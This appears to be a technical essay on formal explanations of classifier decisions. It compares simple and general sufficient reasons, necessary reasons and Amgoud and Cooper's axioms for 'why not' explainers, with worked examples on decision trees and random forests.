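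This difference determines how much a simple explanation can convey. An explainer for classes returns a whole set of reasons, so it can list {blood type = A} and {blood type = B} as separate reasons for "yes" instead of putting the "or" inside a literal. Any general explanation can be split this way. For example, "type A or B, and underweight or overweight" becomes 2 × 2 = 4 simple sets. For a class, then, simplicity makes the answer longer but need not remove anything from it. Susan's own explanation, however, cannot include the second reason, because {blood type = B} is not part of her instance.

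An explanation can violate feasibility and still be simple. Some of the "why not" explanations in Amgoud and Cooper's 2026 paper consist of values that the instance lacks and that would change its class. One explanation for Susan is {blood type = O, weight = normal}, which shares nothing with her instance, yet each literal has a single value. Type AB with normal weight would also give her a "no", but it needs a separate explanation because the notation cannot express "AB or O". Such explanations satisfy Amgoud and Cooper's novelty axiom, which requires an explanation to share no literal with the instance. Only the empty set satisfies both novelty and feasibility, so an explainer that must always return a non-empty explanation cannot satisfy both axioms. Their framework therefore makes feasibility optional, although it allows only simple explanations.

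*On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* goes further and defines an explanation as a set of features without values. The explanation {blood type} means that fixing blood type at the instance's own value is enough to guarantee the class. This notation cannot express a second value for a feature or a value the instance does not have, so every explanation is automatically feasible and simple.

### Why two values hide the restriction

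A feature with two values has only simple literals, so feasibility has no general literal to exclude. Feasibility does exclude the set {exam = 1, exam = 0}, but this loses no information, because the set, read as "or", means only that the applicant either passed the exam or did not.

Ji and Darwiche prove a stronger version of this point. They compare two conditions that guarantee an instance's class. The complete reason is the weakest such condition built with "and" and "or" from literals in the instance. The general reason is the weakest one that can also use other literals that the instance implies. When every feature has two values, the two conditions are equivalent because both are built from the same literals. For example, the only informative literal that exam = 1 implies is exam = 1 itself.

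With more values the building blocks multiply. Take a feature with k values and an instance that has one of them. A literal is true of the instance if its set of permitted values includes the instance's value. Each of the other k − 1 values can be in the set or not, which gives 2^(k−1) sets. One of these permits every value and so tells us nothing. That leaves 2^(k−1) − 1 informative literals, of which exactly one is simple:

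| Values of the feature | Informative literals true of an instance | Simple literals among them |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 1 |
| 4 | 7 | 1 |
| 10 | 511 | 1 |

For Susan's blood type, the seven permitted sets are {A}, {A, B}, {A, AB}, {A, O}, {A, B, AB}, {A, B, O} and {A, AB, O}. Feasibility leaves only {A}.

The last row matters for numerical features, because nine thresholds are enough to divide a number such as income into ten intervals. Most of the 511 literals would be odd to tell anyone, such as "your income is in the second, fifth or ninth interval". If we allow only unbroken ranges, an applicant in the fifth interval has five possible lower ends and six possible upper ends. Leaving out the range that covers everything gives 5 × 6 − 1 = 29 literals, which is still many more than the one simple literal.

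An explanation either omits a feature or uses one of its 2^(k−1) − 1 literals, so each feature has 2^(k−1) options, and multiplying these gives the number of whole explanations. Susan's age, blood type and weight have two, four and three values, so 2 × 8 × 4 = 64 general explanations are true of her. Only 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 of them are simple. Under classifier 1, 16 of the 64 guarantee her class, compared with three of the eight. The loss is smaller than the difference between 16 and three, because 13 of the 16 are just narrower versions of the other three.

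### The case for the axiom

Feasibility requires every explanation to be contained in some instance, which rules out explanations that no input could satisfy. Ruling those out would justify only a weaker requirement, consistency, under which at least one instance must satisfy each explanation. "Blood type A or B" is consistent, although no instance contains it.

Another argument is that an explanation should be about the person who asked for it. Without the later version of feasibility, an explainer could tell Susan that she is susceptible because of {blood type = B}. That set guarantees "yes" for patients of her age, so validity would not rule it out, but it is false of her. Here too the axiom excludes more than the argument requires, since "A or B" is true of Susan. Ji and Darwiche also require an explanation to be true of the instance, so they too would reject {blood type = B}. A defender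 of feasibility can reply that "A or B" still mentions a blood type Susan doesn't have, and that she asked about her own case. The strength of this reply depends on whether she wants to know only which of her characteristics mattered, or also what about them mattered.

Amgoud and Cooper give a practical motive for feasibility in "why not" questions, because an explanation that is part of the instance can show which features need new values. The person may still be unable to change those features. Susan's being 55 or over satisfies the axiom, for example, but she cannot lower her age. In work on counterfactual advice, "feasible" usually means that someone could act on the advice. *FACE* (Poyiadzi, Sokol and colleagues, 2019) objects to telling low-skilled mortgage applicants to double their salary, and *Diverse and Plausible Algorithmic Recourse via Tractable Recourse Distributions* (2026)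 requires that immutable features stay as they are.

Feasibility also makes the theory tidier. Once we know the instance, the features that an explanation mentions determine the whole explanation, so *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* can leave the values out of its definition. Making an explanation apply to more instances then always means dropping a feature. With general literals, one can instead widen a literal without dropping it, so the features no longer determine the explanation. Ji and Darwiche give an example with two features, X and Y, each with more than two values. The class holds if X = 1 and Y is 1 or 2, or if X is 1 or 2 and Y = 1. For the instance X = 1, Y = 1, these two conditions are different explanations that mention the same features, and neither is more general than the other. Ji and Darwiche therefore need separate requirements for making literals as wide as possible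 and for using as few features as possible. This is a drawback of general explanations, and it gives a theorist some reason to prefer simple ones.

Amgoud and colleagues defend the axiom differently, writing that feasibility "defines the (feature-based) type of explanations". They treat feasibility and validity as mandatory, and their classification of conflicts among axioms covers only sets that include both. But they describe feature-based explanations as those that identify the input features contributing to the output, and "blood type is A or B" does that too. Also requiring such explanations to be partial assignments is a decision about what to study. That decision is reasonable, since most of the literature had already made it, but it does not show that general explanations are worse.

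Amgoud and Ben-Naim build explanations from literals because people find them easy to interpret. They cite cognitive science research showing that people expect an explanation to give the key factors behind an output. That finding favours short explanations, but it is irrelevant to whether a key factor may have two values. Most people would find "blood type A or B" about as easy to understand as "blood type A", although a list of seven permitted values out of ten would be harder.

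## What do simple explanations leave out when a feature has many values?

Susan's simple sufficient reasons are {blood type = A} and {weight = over} under both classifiers, even though they classify some other patients differently. Ji and Darwiche still require an explanation to be true of Susan and to guarantee her class, but they allow general literals such as blood type in {A, B}. Her explanations then differ between the two classifiers.

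### General sufficient reasons

Let κ be the classifier and x the instance. A general term is a set of general literals with at most one literal per feature. An instance satisfies the term if its value for each feature mentioned is among the permitted ones. A general term E is a general sufficient reason for the decision on x when it meets three conditions:

1. The instance x satisfies E, and κ(y) = κ(x) for every instance y that satisfies E.
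2. E is as weak as possible: no other general term meets condition 1 and applies to every instance that E applies to.
3. E uses a minimal set of features: no general term that meets conditions 1 and 2 uses only some of E's features.

One can weaken a general term by dropping a literal or by adding a permitted value.

We can find Susan's general sufficient reasons by taking each set of weights that includes hers and looking for the largest set of blood types that includes A and leaves only "yes" cells. As before, we consider only patients aged 55 and over and leave Susan's age out of her reasons.

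| Permitted weights | Widest blood types, classifier 1 | Widest blood types, classifier 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Over | any | any |
| Under, over | A, B, AB | A, O |
| Normal, over | A, B | any |
| Any | A, B | A, O |

A feature drops out when any value will do. For classifier 1, the third row is a narrower version of the fourth, so three terms meet the first two conditions:

- {weight = over}
- {blood type in {A, B}}
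- {blood type in {A, B, AB}, weight in {under, over}}

The last one uses both features, so condition 3 excludes it. For classifier 2, only {blood type in {A, O}} and {weight in {over, normal}} remain, and each uses a single feature.

Susan's friend with blood type O and a normal weight can now learn more from Susan's explanation. Under classifier 2 she satisfies both reasons, so her class must be "yes". Under classifier 1 she satisfies neither, but that doesn't prove her class is "no", because an underweight patient with type AB also satisfies neither and is a "yes". She can still infer that some patients with type O get "no", since otherwise the set {A, B} would have included O.

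General literals remove only part of the ambiguity. Susan's simple reasons fit 63 classifiers, which differ in the six cells for patients who are neither overweight nor type A. In each classifier, a blood type joins A in the general literal exactly when its whole column is "yes", and a weight joins "over" exactly when its whole row is "yes". The blood types that join can be any of the seven sets that leave out at least one of B, AB and O, including the empty set. The weight that joins can be "under", "normal" or neither. This gives 7 × 3 = 21 possible explanations for the 63 classifiers.

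No other classifier has the same explanation as Classifier 2, so a reader who knows that both reasons are as wide as possible can work out the whole table from them. Classifier 1 shares its explanation with six other classifiers. The largest such group contains 25 classifiers. In these, no other column or row is "yes" throughout, and the general reasons are the same as the simple ones.

### Why condition 3 is needed

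The excluded term {blood type in {A, B, AB}, weight in {under, over}} is true of Susan, guarantees her class and cannot be widened, but it cites two features when either would be enough. If we replace each literal with Susan's own value, we get {blood type = A, weight = over}, which is only a weak sufficient reason.

Ji and Darwiche prove that this always happens when a term violates condition 3. Suppose that E and another term both meet the first two conditions, but the other term uses only some of E's features. Fixing just those features at the instance's values satisfies the other term and therefore guarantees the class, so E mentions at least one feature that isn't needed.

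Condition 3 also ensures that general reasons lose nothing that simple ones contain. If we narrow each literal of a general sufficient reason to the instance's own value, we get a simple sufficient reason, and every simple sufficient reason arises in this way. To see why none is missing, take any simple sufficient reason R:

1. Add values to R's literals for as long as the class is still guaranteed. There are finitely many values, so this must stop at a term that we cannot weaken further.
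2. No feature drops out on the way. If one did, the others would guarantee the class without it, and R would not have been minimal.
3. No term that meets conditions 1 and 2 can use only some of R's features, because narrowing it would give a sufficient part of the instance smaller than R.

The result is a general sufficient reason that narrows back to R. General and simple reasons therefore use the same combinations of features, but general reasons also include the other values that would have worked equally well.

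However, condition 3 discards some true information. Of the three terms, only the excluded one applies to an underweight patient with type AB. Susan's two general sufficient reasons cover all nine of classifier 1's "yes" cells except this patient's.

### The general reason

Ji and Darwiche compute these explanations from a single formula, the general reason. Its literals need only be true of the instance, while the complete reason can use only the instance's own literals.

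Each formula comes from an operator. Let Δ be a formula that is true of exactly the instances in the class, and let Δ|v be what remains of Δ after we fix the feature X at the value v. If v is the instance's own value for X, the two operators turn Δ into

- (Δ|v) ∧ (X = v ∨ Δ|u) ∧ …, with one bracket for every other value u of X, for the complete reason
- Δ ∧ (Δ|v), for the general reason.

We apply the operator for each feature in turn, in any order. Ji and Darwiche call the second operator a selection operator because it selects each instance y of the class that stays in the class when we reset any of its features to the values in x. The complete reason is stricter and selects y only if y stays in the class however we change the features on which it differs from x.

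An underweight patient with type AB blood differs from Susan on both features. Under classifier 1, resetting her blood type to Susan's gives an underweight patient with type A, which is a "yes". Resetting her weight instead gives an overweight patient with type AB, also a "yes", and resetting both gives Susan. The general reason therefore includes this patient, but the complete reason does not, because some changes to the two features on which she differs lead to "no".

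Susan has blood type A, and every patient with type A is a "yes", so Δ|v is true when v is type A, and Δ ∧ true is Δ. The same holds for her weight. Her general reason is therefore Δ, which covers all nine "yes" cells, while her complete reason, "blood type = A or weight = over", covers six.

All 63 classifiers have "yes" throughout Susan's column and row, so the same argument works for each. Her general reason is different for every classifier, her general sufficient reasons take only 21 forms, and her simple reasons are the same for all 63.

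A patient's general reason doesn't always describe the whole class. Classifier 1 returns "no" for a patient of normal weight with blood type AB and for an underweight patient with type O, but changing the second patient's blood type to AB gives a "yes". The first patient's general reason doesn't cover the second patient.

Joining all the simple sufficient reasons with "or" gives back the complete reason, but joining all the general sufficient reasons does not always give back the general reason, as the missing ninth cell shows. Ji and Darwiche conclude that the general reason may have uses beyond producing these explanations.

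### From a decision tree to a list of reasons

For a decision tree, one can write down the general reason without applying the operator. Ji and Darwiche draw classifier 1 as a tree that first tests age and returns "no" for anyone under 55. It then tests weight and returns "yes" for overweight patients. For the others it tests blood type, and underweight patients get "no" only if they have type O, while patients of normal weight get "no" if they have type AB or O.

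The method works from the leaves up. A leaf with the instance's class becomes "true", and any other leaf becomes "false". A node that tests a feature becomes one condition per branch, joined by "and". For the branch that the instance takes, the condition is the formula for the subtree below. For any other branch, the condition is "the feature has none of this branch's values, or the formula for the subtree below holds".

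For Susan, this gives:

- **Blood type node for underweight patients:** blood type in {A, B, AB}
- **Blood type node for normal weight:** blood type in {A, B}
- **Weight node:** (weight in {normal, over} or blood type in {A, B, AB}) and (weight in {under, over} or blood type in {A, B})
- **Age node:** the formula for the weight node, and age of 55 or over

Each bracket at the weight node blocks one route to a "no". For example, the first excludes underweight patients with type O. The method also works for decision graphs, in which several branches can lead to the same node.

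A second algorithm turns the formula into general sufficient reasons. It starts with each literal as a list of one term. At an "or" it merges the lists for the two sides. At an "and" it combines every term on one side with every term on the other, and where both mention the same feature, it keeps only the values that both permit. Combining Susan's two brackets gives four terms:

| | weight in {under, over} | blood type in {A, B} |
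|---|---|---|
| **weight in {normal, over}** | weight = over | weight in {normal, over}, blood type in {A, B} |
| **blood type in {A, B, AB}** | weight in {under, over}, blood type in {A, B, AB} | blood type in {A, B} |

The algorithm then deletes terms that are narrower versions of others, which removes the top right cell. It also deletes terms that use unnecessary features, which removes the bottom left cell. The remaining two cells are Susan's general sufficient reasons, and the last step adds her age to both.

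The algorithm may delete a term for using an extra feature only if that feature occurs nowhere else in the formula. Otherwise, a later step might add the feature to the shorter term, which would then no longer be shorter. On an arbitrary formula, the procedure could also miss terms that appear only by taking the consensus of other terms. Ji and Darwiche prove that formulas built from decision graphs in this way never need the consensus step.

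Writing down the general reason takes time proportional to the size of the graph. Listing the reasons can take much longer, because every "and" multiplies the number of terms. If a formula has 20 brackets joined by "and", and each contains two features joined by "or" that occur nowhere else, there are 2²⁰ reasons, or about a million.

### Numbers cut into intervals

The difference between simple and general reasons matters most for numerical features. Ji and Darwiche give the example of a decision tree that splits age at 18 and 40, and body mass index (BMI) at 25, 27 and 30. The tree returns "yes" for a 42-year-old with a BMI of 28.

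The person's own intervals are "40 or over" and "27 to under 30", and a simple literal can use no others. The only simple sufficient reason is the whole instance: age of 40 or over, and BMI from 27 to under 30. There are two general sufficient reasons:

- age of 18 or over, and BMI of 27 or over
- age of 40 or over, and BMI of 25 or over

The simple reason suggests that a BMI of 32 might have changed the result, but both general reasons show that it would not have. Together, the general reasons also show that the tree does not return "yes" for people aged 18 to under 40 with a BMI from 25 to under 27, a group that neither reason covers. If it did, a single wider reason could replace both.

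Simple reasons also depend on thresholds that make no difference to the result. Suppose someone adds a test to the tree for whether BMI is below 29, with the same outcome on either side. The classifier is still the same function of age and BMI, but the person's interval is now "27 to under 29", so the simple reason becomes narrower. The general reasons don't change, because a literal that is as wide as possible includes both sides of a threshold that has no effect. A forest of 100 trees can have hundreds of thresholds for one feature, so the interval in a simple reason may be very narrow even if neither endpoint affects the result.

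General literals have a weakness too. They can have gaps, because Ji and Darwiche treat intervals as unordered values. For example, the term that condition 3 excluded for Susan includes weight in {under, over}, which skips the middle value.

### Explanations before condition 3

Choi, Shih and colleagues (2020) introduced the first explanations with general literals in *On Symbolically Encoding the Behavior of Random Forests*. They wanted to express in logic the behaviour of random forests, which are sets of decision trees that vote on the class, including forests whose numerical inputs are divided into intervals. According to Ji and Darwiche, these explanations meet conditions 1 and 2 but need not meet condition 3.

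Susan would therefore get all three terms for classifier 1, including the one with both features. Ji and Darwiche object that such an explanation may not narrow to a simple sufficient reason. But the three terms together cover all nine "yes" cells. The terms that meet conditions 1 and 2 together always make up the general reason, because any term that guarantees the class and is true of the instance implies that reason. The older definition therefore suits someone studying the classifier, while condition 3 suits someone who wants to know which features were enough in one case.

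### Explanations taken from a path

A path through a decision tree looks like a general explanation. In the tree for classifier 1, an underweight patient of 55 or over with blood type B reaches "yes" by passing three tests: age of 55 or over, weight = under, and blood type in {A, B, AB}. Paths often contain tests that aren't needed, so Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2022), in *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees*, introduced path explanations, which are minimal subsets of a path's tests that still guarantee the class.

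*On Explaining Decision Trees* (2020) describes a test for unnecessary literals. A literal can be removed if the remaining literals still conflict with every path to another class. The test takes time at most quadratic in the size of the tree, which is faster than solving the same problem for classifiers in general.

For the patient with type B, the path explanation is the whole path, because none of its three literals can be removed. Without weight = under, the remaining literals are age of 55 or over and blood type in {A, B, AB}. A patient of normal weight with type AB can satisfy both and gets "no". Without the blood type literal, the explanation would also cover an underweight patient with type O, and without the age literal, it would cover patients under 55.

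Yet this patient's age and blood type are enough to determine the decision without her weight. Her general sufficient reason is {age of 55 or over, blood type in {A, B}}, which the path explanation misses because no path in this tree consists of those two tests. Another tree for the same classifier could test blood type before weight and send types A and B straight to "yes", and its path explanation would be the better one.

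Ji and Darwiche's main objection is that path explanations depend on the tree's structure, whereas general sufficient reasons depend only on the function the tree computes. They also give a small tree with only two-valued features in which one of the instance's sufficient reasons does not correspond to any path explanation. However, path explanations take little computation, and readers can check them against the tree by eye.

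### Inflating a simple reason

The algorithm in *Delivering Inflated Explanations* widens a simple sufficient reason one feature at a time. If the feature's values are unordered, it tries each missing value and keeps those with which the reason still guarantees the decision.

One of the paper's example classifiers predicts accident risk from a driver's age group and the colour of the car. It returns "no risk" for adults, and "risk" for junior and senior drivers if the car is red, blue, green or black. The only sufficient reason for a junior driver with a red car contains both features. The algorithm tries to add "adult", which fails, then "senior", which works. It then adds blue, green and black, and rejects silver and white. The result is {age group in {junior, senior}, colour in {red, blue, green, black}}, which here describes the whole "risk" class.

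For a numerical feature, the algorithm moves the ends of a range in small steps, so the result has no gaps. Another example in the paper is a student's grade. The final score is either the mark for an optional project or a weighted sum of the quiz (30%), exam (60%) and homework (10%), whichever is larger. Scores from 7 to under 9 earn a B. A student with 5 in the quiz, 10 in the exam, 5 in the homework and 8 in the project gets a B, and the quiz and project marks alone guarantee it.

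To find the highest quiz mark it can allow, the algorithm assumes full marks in the exam and homework. These contribute 7 points, so the quiz mark must stay below 2 ÷ 0.3, or about 6.67. With steps of 0.2, the algorithm stops at 6.6. The quiz mark can fall to 0 because the project alone is enough for a B. For similar reasons, the project mark can range from 7 to 8.8. The inflated explanation is "quiz from 0 to 6.6, and project from 7 to 8.8". It is correct but slightly too narrow, since it leaves out project marks between 8.8 and 9 that would also work.

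For features with unordered values, the definitions of inflated explanations and general sufficient reasons agree. An inflated explanation uses the features of a simple sufficient reason, and none of its literals can include another value, which is exactly what the three conditions require. However, the algorithm returns only one explanation at a time, which depends on the order in which it widens the features. In the BMI example, widening age first gives "18 or over, and BMI of 27 or over", while widening BMI first gives the other reason.

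Some general sufficient reasons are out of its reach in any order. Suppose that X and Y each have the values 1 to 4, the instance is X = 1, Y = 1, and the class consists of six cells:

| | Y = 1 | Y = 2 | Y = 3 | Y = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X = 1 | yes | yes | yes | no |
| X = 2 | yes | yes | no | no |
| X = 3 | yes | no | no | no |
| X = 4 | no | no | no | no |

The term {X in {1, 2}, Y in {1, 2}} is a general sufficient reason, but the algorithm can't find it. If it begins with X, it always adds both 2 and 3 to X's values, after which Y can only be 1. If it begins with Y, the same happens with the features swapped. To find the term, the algorithm would have to stop widening the first feature after adding 2.

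### Measured sizes and run times

*Delivering Inflated Explanations* reports a test on random forests of 100 trees, trained on 38 public datasets, with numerical features cut at the trees' thresholds. A selection of the results:

| Dataset | Features | Features in the explanation | Values or intervals added | Seconds, simple reason | Seconds, inflated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| xd6 | 9 | 3.0 | 0.0 | 0.07 | 0.06 |
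| lending | 9 | 2.2 | 1.7 | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| adult | 12 | 5.6 | 7.0 | 0.19 | 0.40 |
| german | 21 | 12.3 | 149.0 | 0.36 | 4.20 |
| magic | 10 | 6.3 | 831.7 | 0.25 | 6.84 |
| wpbc | 33 | 19.9 | 211.2 | 0.80 | 144.48 |

All the figures except the number of features are averages. In half the datasets, inflation added more than 100 values or intervals on average. It added none in three datasets, including xd6, because their features have only two values.

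The time per inflated explanation averaged 7.11 seconds over the 38 datasets, with a median of about half a second. The wpbc dataset accounts for more than half of the total across datasets. Inflation is slow when there are many intervals because the algorithm must recheck the guarantee for every value it tries.

These numbers show that simple reasons for forests usually leave out a lot, but they don't measure how much of that is useful. Adding 800 thin intervals might move a limit a long way or hardly at all. Inflation also never reduces the number of features, and an explanation with 20 features is hard to read no matter how wide its ranges are.

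### All the reasons of a forest

Inflation produces one explanation per run. In *Circuit Representations of Random Forests with Applications to XAI*, Ji and Darwiche (2026) instead compute the general reason for a random forest's decision, which takes longer but contains the information needed to find all the explanations.

Ji and Darwiche first need a formula for each class of the forest. With two classes, the forest returns a class if enough trees vote for it. They count the votes with a sorting network, a fixed arrangement of comparisons that puts any list in order. The network places every "true" vote before every "false" one, so its fourth output is true exactly when at least four trees voted for the class. Each comparison takes two votes and outputs their "or" as the larger and their "and" as the smaller. These operations also work on formulas, so the network can take the trees' formulas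 instead of their votes, and its fourth output is then a formula for "at least four trees choose this class".

With three or more classes, a class can win with fewer than half of the votes, so counting its own votes isn't enough. The method instead compares the classes in pairs. In a forest of n trees, class c has at least as many votes as class d exactly when the number of trees that vote for c plus the number that don't vote for d is at least n. A sorting network with 2n inputs can check this.

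Building these formulas is usually fast. On the magic dataset, with a forest of 25 trees, it was more than a thousand times faster than an earlier method that turns the forest into a decision graph. On iris, with 100 trees, the two methods took almost the same time.

The general reason, however, requires a second stage that converts the formula into a suitable decision graph, because it can be computed quickly only from such a graph. Ji and Darwiche give an algorithm for this conversion but no useful limit on how long it can take. They acknowledge that it takes more computation than methods that search for a single explanation. Once the graph exists, though, the general reason for any decision of the forest can be computed in time proportional to the graph's size. The same formula also yields general necessary reasons, which Ji and Darwiche use to find every smallest change that would alter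 a decision.

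## Why is "change this part" unreliable when a feature has many values?

Susan's necessary reason in the table for classifier 1 is {blood type = A, weight = over}. It answers a "why not" question by naming what would have to change before the classifier returned "no". Her blood type has three other values and her weight has two, so there are six ways to change both:

| New weight | New type B | New type AB | New type O |
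|---|---|---|---|
| Underweight | yes | yes | no |
| Normal weight | yes | no | no |

Only three of the six changes alter the decision. Ji and Darwiche point out that Susan would get "no" with type O and a normal weight, but would still get "yes" with type AB and underweight. The necessary reason is still correct, because its definition requires that at least one change works. Susan has the same necessary reason under classifier 2, but there the decision changes only if she is underweight with type B or AB. Both of those changes fail under classifier 1, so no change works under both.

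This can't happen when every feature has two values. Darwiche and Ji describe Luna, who applies to an academic programme whose classifier uses five yes-or-no features. She has applied before, is from a rich hometown, has worked, has good grades and passed the exam, and the classifier admits her. One of her necessary reasons is {rich hometown = 1}. That feature has only one other value, and the classifier would reject her with it. Another necessary reason is {exam = 1, good grades = 1}. There is only one way to change both features, and it also leads to rejection.

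If the features in a necessary reason have k₁, …, kₘ values, there are (k₁ − 1) × … × (kₘ − 1) ways to change all of them. If each feature has two values, there is only one way. With two numerical features divided into ten intervals each, there are 81 ways, and the definition guarantees only that at least one of them changes the decision.

The weak definition is still the usual one. *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) requires only that, when the named features can vary, "there is an assignment to the features that changes the prediction". *Unifying Formal Explanations* (2026) also defines contrastive reasons as sets of features, without values.

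### Nine axioms for "why not" explainers

Amgoud and Cooper state the missing guarantee as an axiom called sceptical validity, one of nine they propose for "why not" explainers. Such an explainer takes a classifier κ and an instance x and returns a set L(x) of partial assignments. The classifier has at least two classes, and each has at least one instance.

The set x ⊖ E contains the instances that differ from x on exactly the literals in E. For Susan and her necessary reason, these are the six cells above. The instance x↓E is x overwritten with the values in E.

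| Axiom | What it requires of every instance x and every E ∈ L(x) |
|---|---|
| Success | L(x) ≠ ∅ |
| Non-triviality | E ≠ ∅ |
| Equivalence | L(x) = L(x′) whenever κ(x) = κ(x′) |
| Feasibility | E ⊆ x |
| Coreness | Every literal in E is core to the class of x |
| Sceptical validity | κ(y) ≠ κ(x) for every y ∈ x ⊖ E |
| Novelty | E ∩ x = ∅ |
| Strong validity | κ(y) ≠ κ(x) for every instance y that contains E |
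| Weak validity | κ(x↓E) ≠ κ(x) |

Success, non-triviality and coreness come from the 2022 list, where non-triviality was called "explainability". The last three axioms suit explanations that give new values, such as {weight = normal}, while sceptical validity suits those that name values the instance already has. If E contains anything not in x, the set x ⊖ E is empty and sceptical validity holds vacuously.

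An explainer that never returns anything satisfies every axiom except success, so success appears in all seven of the conflicts that Amgoud and Cooper identify. The last column of this table is not in their paper:

| Axioms that conflict with success | Source of the conflict | Still there if all features have two values? |
|---|---|---|
| Non-triviality, coreness | A class may have no core literal | yes |
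| Feasibility, sceptical validity | Every part of x may have a change that leaves the class as it was | **no** |
| Novelty, strong validity | Every set of new values may also occur in an instance of the same class | yes |
| Non-triviality, feasibility, novelty | A non-empty part of x shares literals with x | yes |
| Feasibility, weak validity | Overwriting x with its own values changes nothing | yes |
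| Non-triviality, equivalence, feasibility | Two instances of a class may have no literal in common | yes |
| Non-triviality, equivalence, novelty | Two instances of a class may use up all the literals between them | yes |

The fourth and fifth conflicts hold for any features. For the other four marked "yes", one small classifier is enough to show the conflict. It checks whether two features, each with the value 0 or 1, are equal. The instances (0, 0) and (1, 1) are both in the class "equal". They have no literal in common, so the class has no core literal, and together they use every literal. Any set of new values for (0, 0) is part of (1, 1), which has the same class.

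So of the seven conflicts, only the one between success, feasibility and sceptical validity depends on features having more than two values.

### A trip to the cinema

Amgoud and Cooper illustrate the conflict with a classifier that decides where to take a friend, given the temperature and the friend's favourite activity:

| | Climbing | Reading | Skiing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hot | beach | beach | beach |
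| Mild | mountain | cinema | cinema |
| Freezing | cinema | cinema | mountain |

On a freezing day, a friend who likes reading goes to the cinema. What could we change to be sure of going somewhere else? Feasibility allows four answers, one for each part of the instance:

- **The empty set:** nothing changes, so the answer is still the cinema.
- **{temperature = freezing}:** hot weather leads to the beach, but mild weather leads to the cinema again.
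- **{activity = reading}:** skiing leads to the mountain, but climbing leads to the cinema.
- **{temperature = freezing, activity = reading}:** three of the four combinations work, but skiing in mild weather leads to the cinema.

Every possible answer allows at least one change that leaves the decision the same, so an explainer must either return nothing, which violates success, or return something that violates feasibility or sceptical validity. The same happens on a mild day for a friend who likes reading. Each of the other seven decisions has at least one reliable reason.

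Adding features to a reliable reason can make it unreliable. Suppose a climber goes to the mountain when it is mild, the beach when it is hot, and the cinema when it is freezing. On a mild day, {temperature = mild} is a reliable reason for the climber's decision, because changing the temperature changes the decision. The longer reason {temperature = mild, activity = climbing} is not reliable, because a skier on a freezing day also goes to the mountain.

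Failures like this are common with numerical features. Suppose a bank divides income into ten intervals and refuses applicants in the lowest five, whatever their other details. An applicant in the third interval could move to any of the four other refused intervals and still be refused. {income = third interval} would satisfy sceptical validity only if the third interval were the only one refused.

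### Why two values remove the conflict

When every feature has two values, an explainer can satisfy success, feasibility and sceptical validity together. The argument is short:

1. Take any instance x. There are at least two classes, so some instance y has a different class from x.
2. Let E be the part of x on which x and y differ. Since E ⊆ x, feasibility holds.
3. Each feature in E has only one other value, so y is the only member of x ⊖ E.
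4. The class of y differs from that of x, so sceptical validity holds.

An explainer that returns every such E satisfies success, non-triviality and feasibility. Amgoud and Cooper define this explainer in their appendix to prove that the three axioms are compatible. With two-valued features, it also satisfies sceptical validity. With more values, step 3 fails because x ⊖ E may contain instances other than y, and we know nothing about their classes.

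The three axioms conflict again if even one feature has a third value. For example, a classifier might return "yes" for people of normal weight and "no" for everyone else, ignoring all other features. For someone overweight, changing to normal weight changes the decision to "yes", but changing to underweight or changing any other feature leaves it at "no". The same construction works for any feature with three or more values, so the axioms conflict exactly when at least one feature has more than two.

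The number of values also affects how hard it is to test a proposed reason. When every feature has two values, the test is to change the named features and look at the result. Amgoud and Cooper give a running time for this test proportional to the number of features, and prove that testing a reason is co-NP-complete when features can have more values.

They also note that the necessary reasons from earlier papers satisfy sceptical validity when all features have two values, which agrees with the argument above. They add that this is also true when core literals exist, but that is too broad, because core literals only make the reasons that consist of them reliable. In the full classifier 1, which includes patients under 55, Susan's age is core to the class "yes", but her other necessary reason, blood type and weight, still fails for three of its six changes.

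### Five types of counterfactual

Amgoud and Cooper's representation theorems sort "why not" explanations into five types. Each theorem has the same form: an explainer satisfies certain axioms if and only if everything it returns is of a certain type. The last column gives the explanations for the reader on the freezing day:

| Type | Condition on E | Axioms | Reading, freezing |
|---|---|---|---|
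| Global necessary | E is not empty, and every instance that does not contain all of E has another class | Coreness, non-triviality | none |
| Sceptical necessary | E ⊆ x, and every instance in x ⊖ E has another class | Feasibility, sceptical validity | none |
| Global sufficient | Every instance that contains E has another class | Strong validity | {hot}, and the five complete instances that don't lead to the cinema |
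| Sceptical sufficient | As for global sufficient, and E shares no literal with x | Novelty, strong validity | {hot}, {hot, climbing}, {hot, skiing}, {mild, climbing} |
| Credulous sufficient | E consists of the values that are new in some instance of another class | Novelty, weak validity | The four above, and {skiing} |

The word "sufficient" has a different meaning here. Susan's sufficient reasons guarantee her own class, whereas these sufficient reasons lead to a different class.

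Most of the theorems do little more than restate definitions. For example, feasibility and sceptical validity together make up the definition of a sceptical necessary reason. One further theorem is that an explainer satisfies success, novelty and weak validity if and only if it ranks all partial assignments, places every credulous sufficient reason above everything else, and returns whatever ranks highest.

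According to Amgoud and Cooper, nearly all existing "why not" explainers return credulous sufficient reasons. Many of them look for the closest instance with a different class, where "closest" may mean the fewest changed features or the smallest distance.

Such reasons always exist, and they avoid Susan's problem because they specify the new values. But their guarantee holds only if everything else stays the same. On a freezing day, {skiing} moves a friend who likes reading from the cinema to the mountain, whereas on a mild day a friend who likes skiing goes to the cinema. {hot} doesn't have this weakness, because hot weather leads to the beach whatever the friend likes.

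### Do necessary reasons suit people better?

Amgoud and Cooper argue that people would prefer necessary reasons where these exist. They cite cognitive science research that found people generally like short explanations. A reliable necessary reason covers every change without listing the new values. For a climber on a hot day, {temperature = hot} is the only global necessary reason for the beach, while there are eight global sufficient reasons against it.

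Comparing one explanation with eight exaggerates the difference, because only two of the eight, {mild} and {freezing}, are minimal. The other six are complete instances that each contain one of those two. It is fairer to compare one explanation with two. The gap does widen as features gain values. With ten temperatures instead of three, one necessary reason could replace nine sufficient ones.

But it could do so only if all nine changes worked. When a feature has two values, a reliable necessary reason always exists but saves nothing, because "change the temperature from hot" and "make it cold" describe the same change. As the number of values grows, a necessary reason can save more, but more changes have to work before it exists.

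Amgoud and Cooper acknowledge that necessary reasons may not exist. They reply that credulous sufficient reasons may not exist either if we accept only those whose features a person can change. This is true, but the same restriction also removes necessary reasons. Under the full classifier 1, all of Susan's sceptical necessary reasons include her age. She can't get younger, so the restriction leaves her with none.

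They did not test the five types on people, so their case rests on general findings about explanations. Also, none of the types specifies the new class, so a friend who wants to go to the mountain learns from {temperature = hot} only how to avoid the beach. Darwiche allows for asking either how to reach a particular class or how to reach any class other than the current one.

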